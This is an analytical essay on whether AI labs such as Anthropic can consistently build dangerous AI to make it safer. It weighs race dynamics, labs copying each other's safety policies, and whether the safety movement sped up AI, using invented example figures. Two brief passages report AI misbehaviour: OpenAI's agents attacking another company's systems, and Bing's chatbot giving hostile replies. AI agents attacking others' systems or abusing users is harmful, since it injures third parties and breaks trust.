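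Pause campaigners have asked Anthropic to take steps that don't require it to believe superintelligence would certainly be fatal. In the discussion of *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*, one of them listed several that the company could take while still competing: asking governments to enforce a worldwide pause, trying to agree with other labs to slow down, and warning the public that AI might soon automate all office jobs. These requests are a good test of sincerity, because a company that races only because others do should want a pause enforced on every lab.

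Anthropic has moved part of the way towards the campaigners' position. According to Fudan University's account of a 2026 Anthropic report, the company thinks a pause by one lab would achieve much less than a joint pause by labs in several countries, including the US and China, that could verify each other's compliance. But Amodei considers a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, so campaigners can't assume he would support one if it became feasible.

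### The critics' own standards

Several of these people fit Walzer's description of the connected critic, who wants the common enterprise to succeed. Yudkowsky helped to create the field, Habryka runs its best-known forum, and Ellen regrets that the field supported Anthropic's founders. They share the fear that Anthropic gives as its reason for existing. Their closeness could also bias them, because people who feel deceived by former allies may judge them more harshly than they would judge strangers.

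Some campaigners are careless about the effects of what they say. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, complained in 2026 that people in the movement to pause or stop AI had called him a mass murderer, and argued that such language was always likely to lead to violence. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* also quotes Yudkowsky's reply that important speech should not be "held hostage to the whim of any madman". He is right that a warning doesn't become false because a violent person believes it. But people who expect labs to foresee how strangers might misuse a model should also think about what strangers might do after hearing someone called a murderer.

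Critics also judge Anthropic by standards it never adopted. Samin compares its lobbying with that of an idealised Anthropic that "truly cared about AI safety". He assumes that such a company would have backed the laws he favours, but someone who truly cared about AI safety could still think SB 1047 was a bad bill.

Ellen defines safety as limiting a system's potential for harm, beginning with its users and extending to society and the natural world. When Anthropic's founders said they would put safety first, they mainly had catastrophes in mind. A company could put safety first in that narrower sense and still work with the military contractor Palantir, as Anthropic has since November 2024, emit carbon, and reduce the income of writers and artists. These may be serious wrongs, but Ellen's criticism of them is external, and he warns that readers who reject his definition will find these parts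 of the essay less useful.

Ellen does try to connect the climate example to Anthropic's own standards. Amodei had said he did not know whether AI raised or lowered energy use overall, but that people should worry if the effect was bad. Ellen thinks AI obviously raises it, because a person whose work AI takes over still uses energy to live, and the model's consumption is added to that. He takes Amodei's uncertainty as a sign of how Amodei will treat larger problems that are damaging to admit. This would be a fair test of honesty if the answer were obvious, but Ellen's argument leaves out any energy AI might save elsewhere, for example by making a factory more efficient, so Amodei's uncertainty may have been genuine.

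## Can building dangerous AI be a consistent way to make it safe?

Building a dangerous technology to make it safer is consistent if the builder lowers the total danger. A careful lab could do that by taking the lead from a reckless one, as long as its entry does not make the other labs rush. Whether this works is mostly a question of fact, and the answer can change as more labs try it.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Anthropic explains to its own model why the company exists, contains its most direct reply to the charge of contradiction. Anthropic calls its work "a calculated bet". It thinks that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier rather than leave it to developers who care less about safety. But Anthropic would prefer the race it is defending its part in to be slower. Near the end, it says that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization"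 would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

### The argument for taking part

Altman had helped to start OpenAI on the same premise, that AI was coming anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called Anthropic's course "a middle way" between refusing to build AI, which would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, and building it too fast, which would be reckless. In November Amodei added that a company run this way could leave the world facing less risk from AI than if the company had never existed. That standard is demanding because it makes Anthropic answerable for how its rivals respond as well as its own models.

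A careful lab might meet the standard by leading, so that the first AI able to cause a catastrophe comes from people who test it properly. It might also help from second or third place, by studying the strongest models and showing rivals and governments what good precautions look like. Anthropic argued in 2023 that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to prove it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophy paper that opposes the race, sets out a related argument for racing, which is that if alignment research advances mainly because frontier AI does, slowing AI down slows the safety work too.

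The whole argument has six premises:

1. Others will build powerful AI whatever the careful lab does.
2. Careful building makes a catastrophe much less likely.
3. The newcomer would be more careful than the labs it displaces.
4. It has a fair chance of leading, or of influencing those who do.
5. Its entry does not add so much racing that the gain disappears.
6. It is permissible to build something that might kill everyone if doing so lowers the total risk.

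Of the six premises, only the last is moral, and the rest are empirical. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), another philosophy paper, points out that people rightly set a very high bar for harming some individuals to possibly benefit others. A critic who rejects the sixth premise for that reason is making an external criticism of the labs, because the founders accept that premise. The founders contradict themselves only if they have no good reason to believe the other five.

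Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so he treats the second premise as open to evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this premise more than he argues for it. The complaint has some force, because Anthropic's head of alignment science says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

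### Is powerful AI coming anyway?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But few had the money or staff to reach the frontier. In Washington, the premise that someone else will build AGI anyway is usually about China. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Trump administration's view that the US can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

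Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that the many people building AI fast may be making a mistake, so their speed does not show that going fast is the best choice even for someone selfish. This matters because people use the race to excuse imposing risks on others and not trying to coordinate.

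The staff who signed the July letter on slowing AI development said that competitive pressure prevents any one lab from slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. If the labs are in that situation, no single lab can prevent AI from being developed, but an agreement among all of them could.

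The prediction that someone will build dangerous AI "anyway" also leaves out when they would build it. If a rival would have built the same system four years later, people lose four years they could have used to prepare when a careful lab builds it now. Losing that time is a downside of taking part, even if the prediction was right.

### A worked example

Some invented figures show how the premises fit together. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless lab leads and 10% if a careful one does, and that so far only careless labs are competing. A careful newcomer would have a 30% chance of leading. If it enters, the risk becomes:

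0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17%

Suppose a new lab's caution lowers the risk from AI by 3 percentage points, but its rivals respond to the added competition by testing less and releasing sooner, as they may. If this extra racing adds 2 points of risk, the new lab still reduces the total by 1 point. If it adds 4, the lab raises the total by 1 point, even though its founders were sincere and as careful as they believed.

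In general, entry helps only if:

gain in the chance of a careful leader × difference in risk > cost of racing

Anthropic could have been right to enter the AI race and still be wrong to keep up its pace, because the harm done by racing can change over time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right on both counts, a lab that made its rivals hurry in 2023 did less harm than one that does so today.

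### Did rivals copy the safety policies?

Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean influence by example. He says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, although Coxon thought his colleagues at Anthropic believed something close to that. In the invented case, suppose rivals copy enough of the newcomer's precautions to cut their risk from 20% to 17%. The total risk then falls to 14.9%, so entry lowers it by 5.1 percentage points instead of 3.

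There is fairly good evidence that other companies copied some of Anthropic's safety practices. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic also reports that some companies adopted filters much like its own against biological weapons. The dates alone don't prove imitation, since the British government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before a summit in November 2023. But the frameworks all tie safeguards to capability thresholds, and three companies are unlikely to have arrived at this design independently within eight months.

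Amodei's own evidence comes from hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He has a stake in this claim and doesn't name a practice that spread this way, but companies competing for scarce researchers have reason to respond.

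More recently, in September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Within three weeks it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence along with Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. Amodei says the accord includes a call for similar steps across the industry. Anthropic's example may have helped bring about the accord, though the White House had its own reasons to act after OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems that summer.

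Labs may copy weaknesses as well, since both of Anthropic's main rivals wrote exceptions for reckless competitors within months of Anthropic widening its own.

A successful race to the top also weakens the case for being in front. Once rivals have cut their risk to 17%, a careful leader is only 7 points safer than a careless one, down from 10. Amodei says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. A lab that wanted to influence its rivals while racing less could therefore aim for second or third place, which is roughly the plan Gwern understood Amodei to have in 2022.

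### What racing costs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that gain from arriving early but bear only part of the danger their speed adds. It covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule limiting their research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%.

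Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, and his results change with the assumptions, so these figures aren't forecasts. The comparisons are more useful. In his main case, each lab races harder when there are more labs. If a single lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the world gains much less safety than it would from a rule that bound them all.

Gan's model also suggests a limit to the race to the top. If every lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25% but kept racing, the risk would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. Rivals could match the share a careful lab devotes to safety and still leave most of the danger, because slowing down would reduce the risk more. The White House accord likewise provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

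*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that, in a simplified race where unsafe development was faster, participants who were behind chose it more often. They also reacted to what their opponent had just done. Companies may not behave like participants in a game, but if they respond similarly, a careful newcomer that gets ahead will make the labs it overtakes less careful. In the worked example, one of those labs still wins 70% of the time.

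### Founding one safer rival after another

People have repeatedly made the argument for a careful newcomer. DeepMind's founders thought they understood the risks unusually well. OpenAI's founders then presented themselves as a safer alternative. In *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of messages released by the company and through litigation, Greg Brockman hopes to "enter the field as a neutral group" and turn the conversation towards humanity winning. A month before the launch, in an email that OpenAI later published, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Five years later, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they did not trust its leaders to be careful enough.

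Suppose three equally careful labs join a field of careless labs one at a time. Each enters with a 30% chance of leading, which lowers every existing lab's chance by the same proportion, and each adds 2 percentage points of risk by making the others race. These figures are also invented.

| Newcomer | Chance that some careful lab leads | Risk removed | Risk added by racing | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
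| First | 30% | 3.0 points | 2.0 points | 1.0 point safer |
| Second | 51% | 2.1 points | 2.0 points | 0.1 points safer |
| Third | 65.7% | 1.5 points | 2.0 points | 0.5 points more dangerous |

Each newcomer reduces risk by less than the one before because it displaces more labs that are as careful as itself, but racing adds the same risk every time. In the worst case, the second lab takes its entire 30% chance from the first, perhaps by hiring its best people and attracting its donors. The second lab then adds 2 points of risk without removing any.

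How well this fits the history depends on how careful each lab was. OpenAI's founders were also worried about a monopoly on AI. In a 2016 email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*, Musk wrote that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A second lab can make a monopoly less likely even if it is no more careful than the first. The table leaves out that benefit, so it is somewhat unfair to OpenAI.

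Anthropic can reply that OpenAI had become careless by 2020, so displacing it was a gain. But if that is true, a lab founded for safety lost its caution within five years, which should lower confidence that the next one will keep it. Anthropic's founders may also have made OpenAI less careful by leaving. If so, they made it more dangerous for OpenAI to win, and that counts against their decision.

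### When every lab thinks it is the careful one

The gain also vanishes if founders overestimate how careful they are. Suppose they believe their lab would bring a 10% risk when the true figure is 18%. They expect to remove 3 percentage points of risk, so they accept the 2 points that racing adds. They actually remove only 0.6 points, so overall risk rises by 1.4 points.

Founders have strong incentives to make this mistake. In *Anthropic*, Matuschak found the company's 2023 essay unpersuasive, partly because it did not discuss the pressure on its founders, funders and staff to accelerate. There is also a selection effect, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. If ten groups consider starting a lab, any one of them can go ahead even when the other nine sensibly decline. When each group makes an honest but imperfect estimate of its own care, the ones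 that go ahead will tend to be those that estimated too high.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that Amodei, Altman and Musk have each justified moving fast by a belief that he would handle safety better than his rivals. They can't all be the most careful, and Tan shows how such a belief changes a race between two developers in which the first to deploy AGI gets all the benefit but both are harmed equally if it goes wrong.

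If the developers consider themselves equally careful, each expects the same damage whoever deploys first. The damage therefore cancels out of the decision, and even an enormous catastrophe does not deter them. If one of them thinks it is more careful, its advantage from going first is:

P(own AI is safe) × prize − cost of investment + damage × [P(own AI is safe) − P(rival's AI is safe)]

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". If the developer's own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance, the premium is a tenth of the damage. The worse the catastrophe a developer fears, the stronger its reason to deploy first. But in Tan's model, the chance that AI is safe grows with the time spent on safety research, so a developer that deploys early to protect the world lowers the chance of safety it was relying on.

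Tan assumes that the rival is ready to deploy and that second place is worth almost nothing. A lab whose nearest competitor is a year behind could use some of that year for testing. Tan also discusses an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers choose whether to race before the race begins, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. So fear of catastrophe might prevent a race from starting but make it worse once it has begun.

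### "If I don't, someone worse will"

Philosophers have long studied a simpler version of the founders' excuse. Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a well-known paper, begins with a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. He admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he refuses. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains why this is awkward for people who judge acts only by their results. If no single person's act makes a difference, they have no grounds for condemning any of the acts, even when their combined results are terrible.

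One of Glover's replies is that an act can matter by setting off a spiral. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on his paper, gives the example of voting for a party that is sure to lose, which may still be worthwhile if it keeps other supporters from giving up. A new lab can start a harmful spiral, in which each company hurries because the others do.

The labs' founders claim more than Glover's scientist, because they say they would do the work better than whoever replaced them. They are closer to George, a chemist invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams in 1973. George opposes chemical weapons but could take a job developing them, and if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. Williams used the case to argue that results are not all that matters, because George would have to act against his deepest convictions.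 But even if only results matter, George can help by working slowly, which a frontier lab that wants to lead can't do because it has to keep up with the developers it fears.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* gives the example of a company that mistreats digital copies of human brains because its competitors would otherwise get ahead. The paper describes this kind of reasoning as having a "perversely self-fulfilling character". If all companies reason this way, they create the competition they feared. They would have no such excuse if they all refused to mistreat the copies. The same logic applies to labs that race because others might be less careful.

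"Be at the frontier to keep AI safe" can therefore be a good rule for one careful lab among careless ones. It defeats its own purpose when several labs follow it and their racing adds more risk than they remove. Several labs clearly follow it, but whether they have added more risk than they removed depends on how much they sped up AI, which the invented figures can't show.

Even if they have, it doesn't follow that any one of them should leave. Anthropic argues against pausing alone because less careful labs would then set the pace, and the same argument applies to leaving. Leaving also doesn't undo the effects of entering, because rivals keep the knowledge and investment they gained from the race. A company that was wrong to start could still be right to stay, but it would then have a strong reason to support a speed limit that binds every lab. Amodei included one in the legislation he proposed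 in November.

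## Did efforts at AI safety make the danger worse?

Safety researchers probably sped up the AI race, mainly through the large language models they helped build at OpenAI. It is much less clear that they made the world more dangerous overall, and the claim that there would have been no race without them goes beyond the evidence.

Since at least the French Revolution, people have accused reformers of causing what they meant to prevent. The economist Albert Hirschman, whose account of exit and voice helps explain the resignations, studied this accusation. He thought that it was sometimes true but that people found it far too attractive.

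### Hirschman's three theses

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), Hirschman sorted the usual objections to reform into three theses. The perversity thesis is that trying to improve something makes it worse. The futility thesis is that the attempt will fail to "make a dent" (reprinted in *Reactionary rhetoric*). The jeopardy thesis is that a reform isn't worth making because it endangers some earlier achievement.

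Hirschman's best example of perversity is the attack on England's Poor Laws, which gave public assistance to the poor. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman, 1988), a lecture that became part of the book, he quotes an essayist who called these laws "the arch-creator of distress". Critics argued that if the idle can get relief, more people will choose to be idle. Parliament acted on this argument in 1834 by making the workhouse the only form of relief and as unpleasant as possible. The results were so cruel that they discredited the argument for decades.

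*Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered* (Shorten, 2015) summarises Hirschman's examples of the other two theses, futility and jeopardy. As the vote spread, the Italian theorists Gaetano Mosca, Vilfredo Pareto and Roberto Michels argued that extending it was futile, because a few people would go on ruling the rest under any constitution. Friedrich von Hayek used the jeopardy thesis against the welfare state when he warned that collectivism endangered liberty.

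Hirschman accepted that reforms can backfire, but he thought they did so much less often than people claimed. More commonly, a side effect cancels part of the benefit and "some positive margin survives". Seat belts, for instance, may make some drivers careless, but they are unlikely to cause more deaths than they prevent. He also suspected that people enjoy discovering perverse effects because it makes them feel cleverer than the reformers.

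He expected such effects to be rare because governments usually make policy in small steps and learn from experience, which gives them a good chance of noticing a perverse effect and correcting it. This is less reassuring about AI, because a lab can revise its safety policy every few months but can't undo what its rivals have learned from a successful product.

A familiar form doesn't make an argument false. In a review of the book, Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, noted that all three arguments are easy to misapply but sometimes carry urgent warnings. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded in *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) that evidence sometimes supports them, but that they are often speculation. Critics of AI safety therefore need to show three things:

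- **A mechanism.** There must be a believable route from the effort to the harm. Hirschman pointed out that unemployment benefit might tempt some people not to work, but nobody gouges out their eyes to claim a disability benefit. A mechanism that works in one case may be absent from another that looks similar.
- **A counterfactual.** The harm must be greater than it would have been without the effort. Most local accounts of a 1936 land reform in Colombia blamed it for landowners' evictions of their tenants. Hirschman went through the record and decided that these accounts had treated the law unfairly.
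- **A net effect.** The harm must outweigh the good the effort did, as it would if seat belts killed more people than they saved.

An immanent critique can succeed without showing that AI safety increased the danger overall. If a lab's caution made its rivals reckless, its norm of caution led others to violate that norm, even if the lab also did enough good to make up for it. But anyone who says that AI safety made the danger worse is making a claim about its net effect.

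### Torres's strong claim

Émile Torres makes the strongest version of the charge in Salon. Torres writes that one could plausibly argue that without the "doomers", Torres's term for people who expect AI to kill everyone, "there probably wouldn't be an AGI race right now at all". In the rest of the article, Torres defends the weaker claim that no other group has done more to speed up the race.

Most of Torres's evidence concerns who founded, funded and inspired the labs. It shows that the movement was deeply involved, but not what would have happened without it. If the movement's funders had refused, others might have provided the money.

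Torres also relies on the 2023 tweet in which Altman called Yudkowsky critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman joked that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for his influence. Altman is a good witness to his own motives, even when he is teasing, but he might have made the same decision without Yudkowsky. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, reports that Thiel's complaints about technological stagnation also pushed Altman towards ambitious technology, including AI.

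"The doomers" did things too different to be judged together, from introducing two people at a conference to training the largest language model in the world. The evidence for each kind of harm is also different.

### Spreading the idea and making introductions

In the 2000s few serious researchers would discuss AGI, and Yudkowsky gave those who would a place to meet. He inspired one of DeepMind's founders and introduced the company to Thiel. Google later bought DeepMind, and fear that Google would control AGI helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Each of these steps is well documented.

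The evidence that DeepMind needed Yudkowsky's conference to get started is weaker. Torres says only that the company might not have started without it, "or at least not when it did". Hassabis was persistent enough that he could probably have found the money elsewhere.

A long causal chain can also be weak even when each link is fairly strong. Suppose there is a 50% chance that DeepMind would have failed without the introduction, and a 50% chance that nobody would have started OpenAI without DeepMind to worry about. The introduction then has only a 25% chance of having been necessary for OpenAI by this route. These figures are invented, and they leave out Yudkowsky's direct influence on OpenAI's founders.

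Much of the progress behind today's models had nothing to do with him. Google researchers with no special interest in AI risk invented the transformer, the design modern language models depend on. Alec Radford then trained the first GPT for reasons unrelated to alignment, though he did it at OpenAI, which was founded by people worried about AI.

Yudkowsky's writing also persuaded many people to work on making AI safe. Anyone who blames him for DeepMind should give him some credit for that. He probably made the race start somewhat earlier, but this case doesn't show that he made the danger worse on balance.

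### The scaling laws and GPT-3

The scaling laws relate a language model's performance to how much data it learns from, how much computing power is used to train it, and how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, it has. Several future founders of Anthropic, most of them then working at OpenAI, published these laws in January 2020.

Scaling laws were valuable because they made the results of an expensive training run more predictable. Suppose a model's errors fall by a tenth each time computing power rises tenfold. A lab can establish this with cheap models, then calculate that a thousandfold increase would reduce errors to about 73% of their original level (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), argues that nobody would have put hundreds of millions of dollars into a training run without this kind of forecast. He admits that nobody knows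 what would have happened otherwise.

GPT-3 was the first major test of the idea. According to Hao's *Empire of AI*, researchers at the time considered a model large if it used a few dozen specialised chips. Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new supercomputer that Microsoft was building for OpenAI. Many of his colleagues doubted this would work, and some argued for a more gradual approach. He insisted, OpenAI's other leaders supported him, and GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

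Amodei defended this on safety grounds, arguing that a delayed release would give OpenAI time to make the model safe before anyone caught up. The plan depended on control over the release, which he did not have. He and his colleagues had helped to create OpenAI's lead, but others decided how to use it, and in June 2020 the company unveiled a service that let outside developers use GPT-3.

Hao's reporting on OpenAI's rivals is the best evidence about the counterfactual:

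- **Google:** Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not adopt the idea until ChatGPT frightened them.
- **DeepMind:** Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, arrived in October 2019 with a memo in favour of scaling language models. GPT-3 persuaded the lab to put more resources into them.
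- **Meta:** researchers asked for more resources after GPT-3, but their leaders weren't interested, so they scraped together what computing power they could.
- **Chinese companies:** Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu took an interest in large models but did not abandon other projects for them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody in China would have given a team $1 billion for such an expensive technology without a clear picture of its use.

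Hao concludes that even in Silicon Valley, no other company spent without restraint on scaling until after ChatGPT. This seriously weakens the claim that somebody else would have done the same at the same time. Google had the transformer, the money and a senior researcher pressing for scaling, but it held back for more than two years after GPT-3.

The executives' hesitation also limits how much GPT-3 can have contributed to scaling by itself. It got researchers interested, but their bosses held back the money until ChatGPT became a hit in late 2022. Executives who said no in 2021 might also have said yes in 2025, when better chips would have made the experiment cheaper. Hao writes that GPT-3 was accelerating "a trend toward ever-larger models", so the trend already existed. Her evidence suggests that without GPT-3, scaling would have come later, probably by years, but not that it would never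 have happened.

How much safety researchers sped up AI development depends on what one imagines removing. Without OpenAI, the same advances might have taken much longer. If OpenAI had existed without Amodei and his colleagues, Sutskever would still have wanted to scale up, and Altman and Brockman would still have wanted something impressive, so OpenAI would probably have done the same work more slowly. If the researchers had built GPT-3 but published nothing, rivals would not have known how it was made but could still have tried the product.

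GPT-3 also had benefits. It gave safety researchers a powerful system to study years before they would otherwise have had one, and it put people who worried about AI in charge of some of the most advanced work. These benefits are real but hard to measure, while the acceleration is well documented.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the technique that critics most often call a safety project that backfired. A language model fresh from its first stage of training continues a piece of text in any way that seems likely, so it might answer a question with another question. In a typical version, developers turn it into an assistant as follows:

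1. People write good answers to sample questions, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model produces several new answers to the same question, and people choose the ones they prefer.
3. A second model learns from these choices to predict how much people will like an answer.
4. The main model practises, and training strengthens whatever earns it a high score from the second model.

In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others showed that a system could learn from human judgments without enormous amounts of human labour. Theirs learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots while people judged less than 1% of what it did. They wanted a way to teach machines goals that are hard to write down as a formula, but a model that does what people want is also easier to sell.

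Habryka argued against research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano's 2023 defence of it. He believed that human feedback was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and he guessed that its effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research.

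Christiano thought other changes mattered more. ChatGPT was easy for anyone to use, whereas earlier models were mainly for developers, and the public had not noticed how much the models had improved since GPT-3. He expected a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have caused a similar sensation.

They could partly check this because OpenAI had released two similar models in 2022, the earlier one trained on the answers that people rated highest and the later one trained with reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the later model was only modestly better. Another participant had tried the earlier model and found ChatGPT far better at dialogue. Neither observation settles the question, since OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models.

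In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for hostile replies. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Habryka took its behaviour as a sign that companies could not sell a chatbot without the technique. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly. Companies need some way to stop a chatbot from insulting customers, but that need also gave them a strong reason to develop the technique themselves.

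One of Christiano's readers argued that if others would have developed the technique anyway, his work made no difference, and if not, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". He is right, but this applies to harm as well as benefit. Safety researchers can't take credit for developing a technique early and also dismiss the acceleration because it would have happened eventually.

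He argued that researchers had to solve the basic problem before they could make progress on harder ones. He hoped to move on to methods in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult to judge alone, and those methods use many of the same parts. He also argued that safety researchers were a small fraction of the field and were not trying to speed it up, so they probably caused a small fraction of its progress. This is a sensible starting assumption, but a few people can have a large effect if they are the first to do something that others copy.

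Christiano conceded that some of the more advanced methods needed models roughly a hundred times larger than he had expected, so he and his colleagues could have worked on something else while they waited. He also conceded that most of the claimed benefits disappear if learning from human judgement can never make superhuman AI safe. He did not believe the approach was hopeless, but many of his critics did.

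He also thought that safety researchers' part in training large language models was a more serious argument against them than their work on human feedback. That seems right, because companies had a clear commercial reason to make their chatbots behave, whereas few wanted to spend a fortune on scaling before OpenAI showed that it worked.

### Warnings that advertised power

People who hear that AI could transform or destroy the world also learn how powerful it might be, and some of them may decide to build it first. henryaj compares the safety movement with the physicist Leo Szilard, who saw in the 1930s that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb possible. Szilard first tried to keep the idea quiet, but when he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, he pushed the US government to build one. The United States built it, although Germany never came close to having one.

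Warnings about AI seem to have drawn a few rich and ambitious people into funding or building it. Musk put money into DeepMind after Hassabis warned him about AI, and he and Altman started OpenAI partly because they feared what Google might do.

There is little sign that warnings about AI's dangers pushed other companies to race. In 2019 OpenAI warned that people could misuse GPT-2 and held back the full model for about nine months. Google and Meta had heard plenty of such warnings by then, but Hao describes their leaders as unmoved until ChatGPT came out. It reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, and that demand seems to have persuaded them.

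The warnings also had benefits that are hard to imagine without them. Governments and employees had to hear about the danger before they could pass safety laws or sign letters asking for a slower pace. Films such as *The Terminator* had already made killer machines familiar, so the movement deserves only part of the credit for public concern and the blame for making AI sound powerful.

In The American Prospect, Hirschman later advised reformers to stop threatening disaster and argue for their proposals on moral grounds. The safety movement can hardly follow this advice, because the disaster is its main reason for wanting reform. But it can avoid telling each government or company that a rival is about to win, since that kind of warning is the most likely to make people hurry.

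### Would waiting have been more dangerous?

Some defenders of rapid scaling argue that slower progress would have increased the danger, because chips keep improving even when AI research stands still. Suppose the computing power available for AI doubles every two years. If the discovery of how to build AGI came six years later, researchers would have eight times as much computing power to use. They could then run many more copies or train a much larger model almost at once, and society would have little time to react. People in the field call this surplus a hardware overhang.

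Altman used this argument in February 2023. Lovely explains in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* that Altman wanted AGI to arrive soon but then improve slowly, so that people could adapt, and thought an early start would leave fewer unused chips. Altman later sought to expand the world's chip production enormously, which would create the stockpile he had wanted to avoid.

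Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the hardware overhang argument in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on their book's website. They expect that an AI smart enough to matter could find better algorithms and chip designs, so progress might become sudden even if the first such system needed much of the world's hardware. They see a great deal of room for improvement because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. Training can also take far more computing power than running the finished model, which leaves developers with enough chips to run thousands of copies once training ends.

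Christiano took the overhang argument more seriously. He thought the effect was real and probably mattered more than the extra safety research people would have done if AI had progressed more slowly in OpenAI's early years. But he thought the other harms of speed, including the loss of time for the safety field to grow, were larger still, so he did not think the argument justified the acceleration.

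The overhang argument is also a perversity thesis, since it claims that caution makes AI more dangerous. Hirschman's suspicion should therefore apply to it as much as to Torres's argument. The overhang argument works best if the supply of chips grows at the same rate whatever AI companies do. But the boom that followed ChatGPT gave chipmakers an enormous new market, so the race that was supposed to use up spare hardware also paid for much more of it.

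### Did they cause the race, or was it inevitable?

"The safety movement caused the race" and "the race was inevitable" can't both be wholly true, because the movement can't have caused a race that would have begun at the same time without it. Hirschman noticed the same difficulty with the perversity and futility arguments against reform, since a reform can't easily be disastrous and have no effect at all.

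Sceptics sometimes contradict themselves by calling AI safety a waste of money, because companies would have done everything anyway, while also blaming it for the race. The labs have a similar problem. They excuse speeding up AI by saying it was coming regardless, but they also say that their presence has changed how other companies behave. Both claims could be true if a newcomer can change how safely AI arrives but not when. That is hard to believe of OpenAI, whose rivals waited for it to show that chatbots could attract the public.

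A more believable middle position is that somebody would probably have built large language models eventually, and OpenAI made it happen sooner. The disagreement is then over how much sooner, and only a few people have offered figures.

| Who made the estimate | What they imagined removing | What it brought forward | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen | OpenAI's existence | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years |
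| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | AGI | About 8 to 16 weeks |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | AGI | About 1 to 4 weeks |
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI | Powerful AI | Perhaps a few days |

The estimates differ so much partly because they are based on different hypotheticals. Ellen imagined a world without OpenAI, while Habryka and Christiano imagined only that one product hadn't launched. A chatbot could also arrive three years early without bringing AGI forward by three years, if later progress depends on chips or ideas that the early chatbot doesn't speed up.

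Christiano thought his own work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. A 0.3% speedup over three years amounts to about three days. His estimate is a wild guess, as he said, and he has an obvious interest in a low figure. For ChatGPT, he accepted Habryka's figure of $10 billion but compared it with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, which makes it an increase of 2% to 5%.

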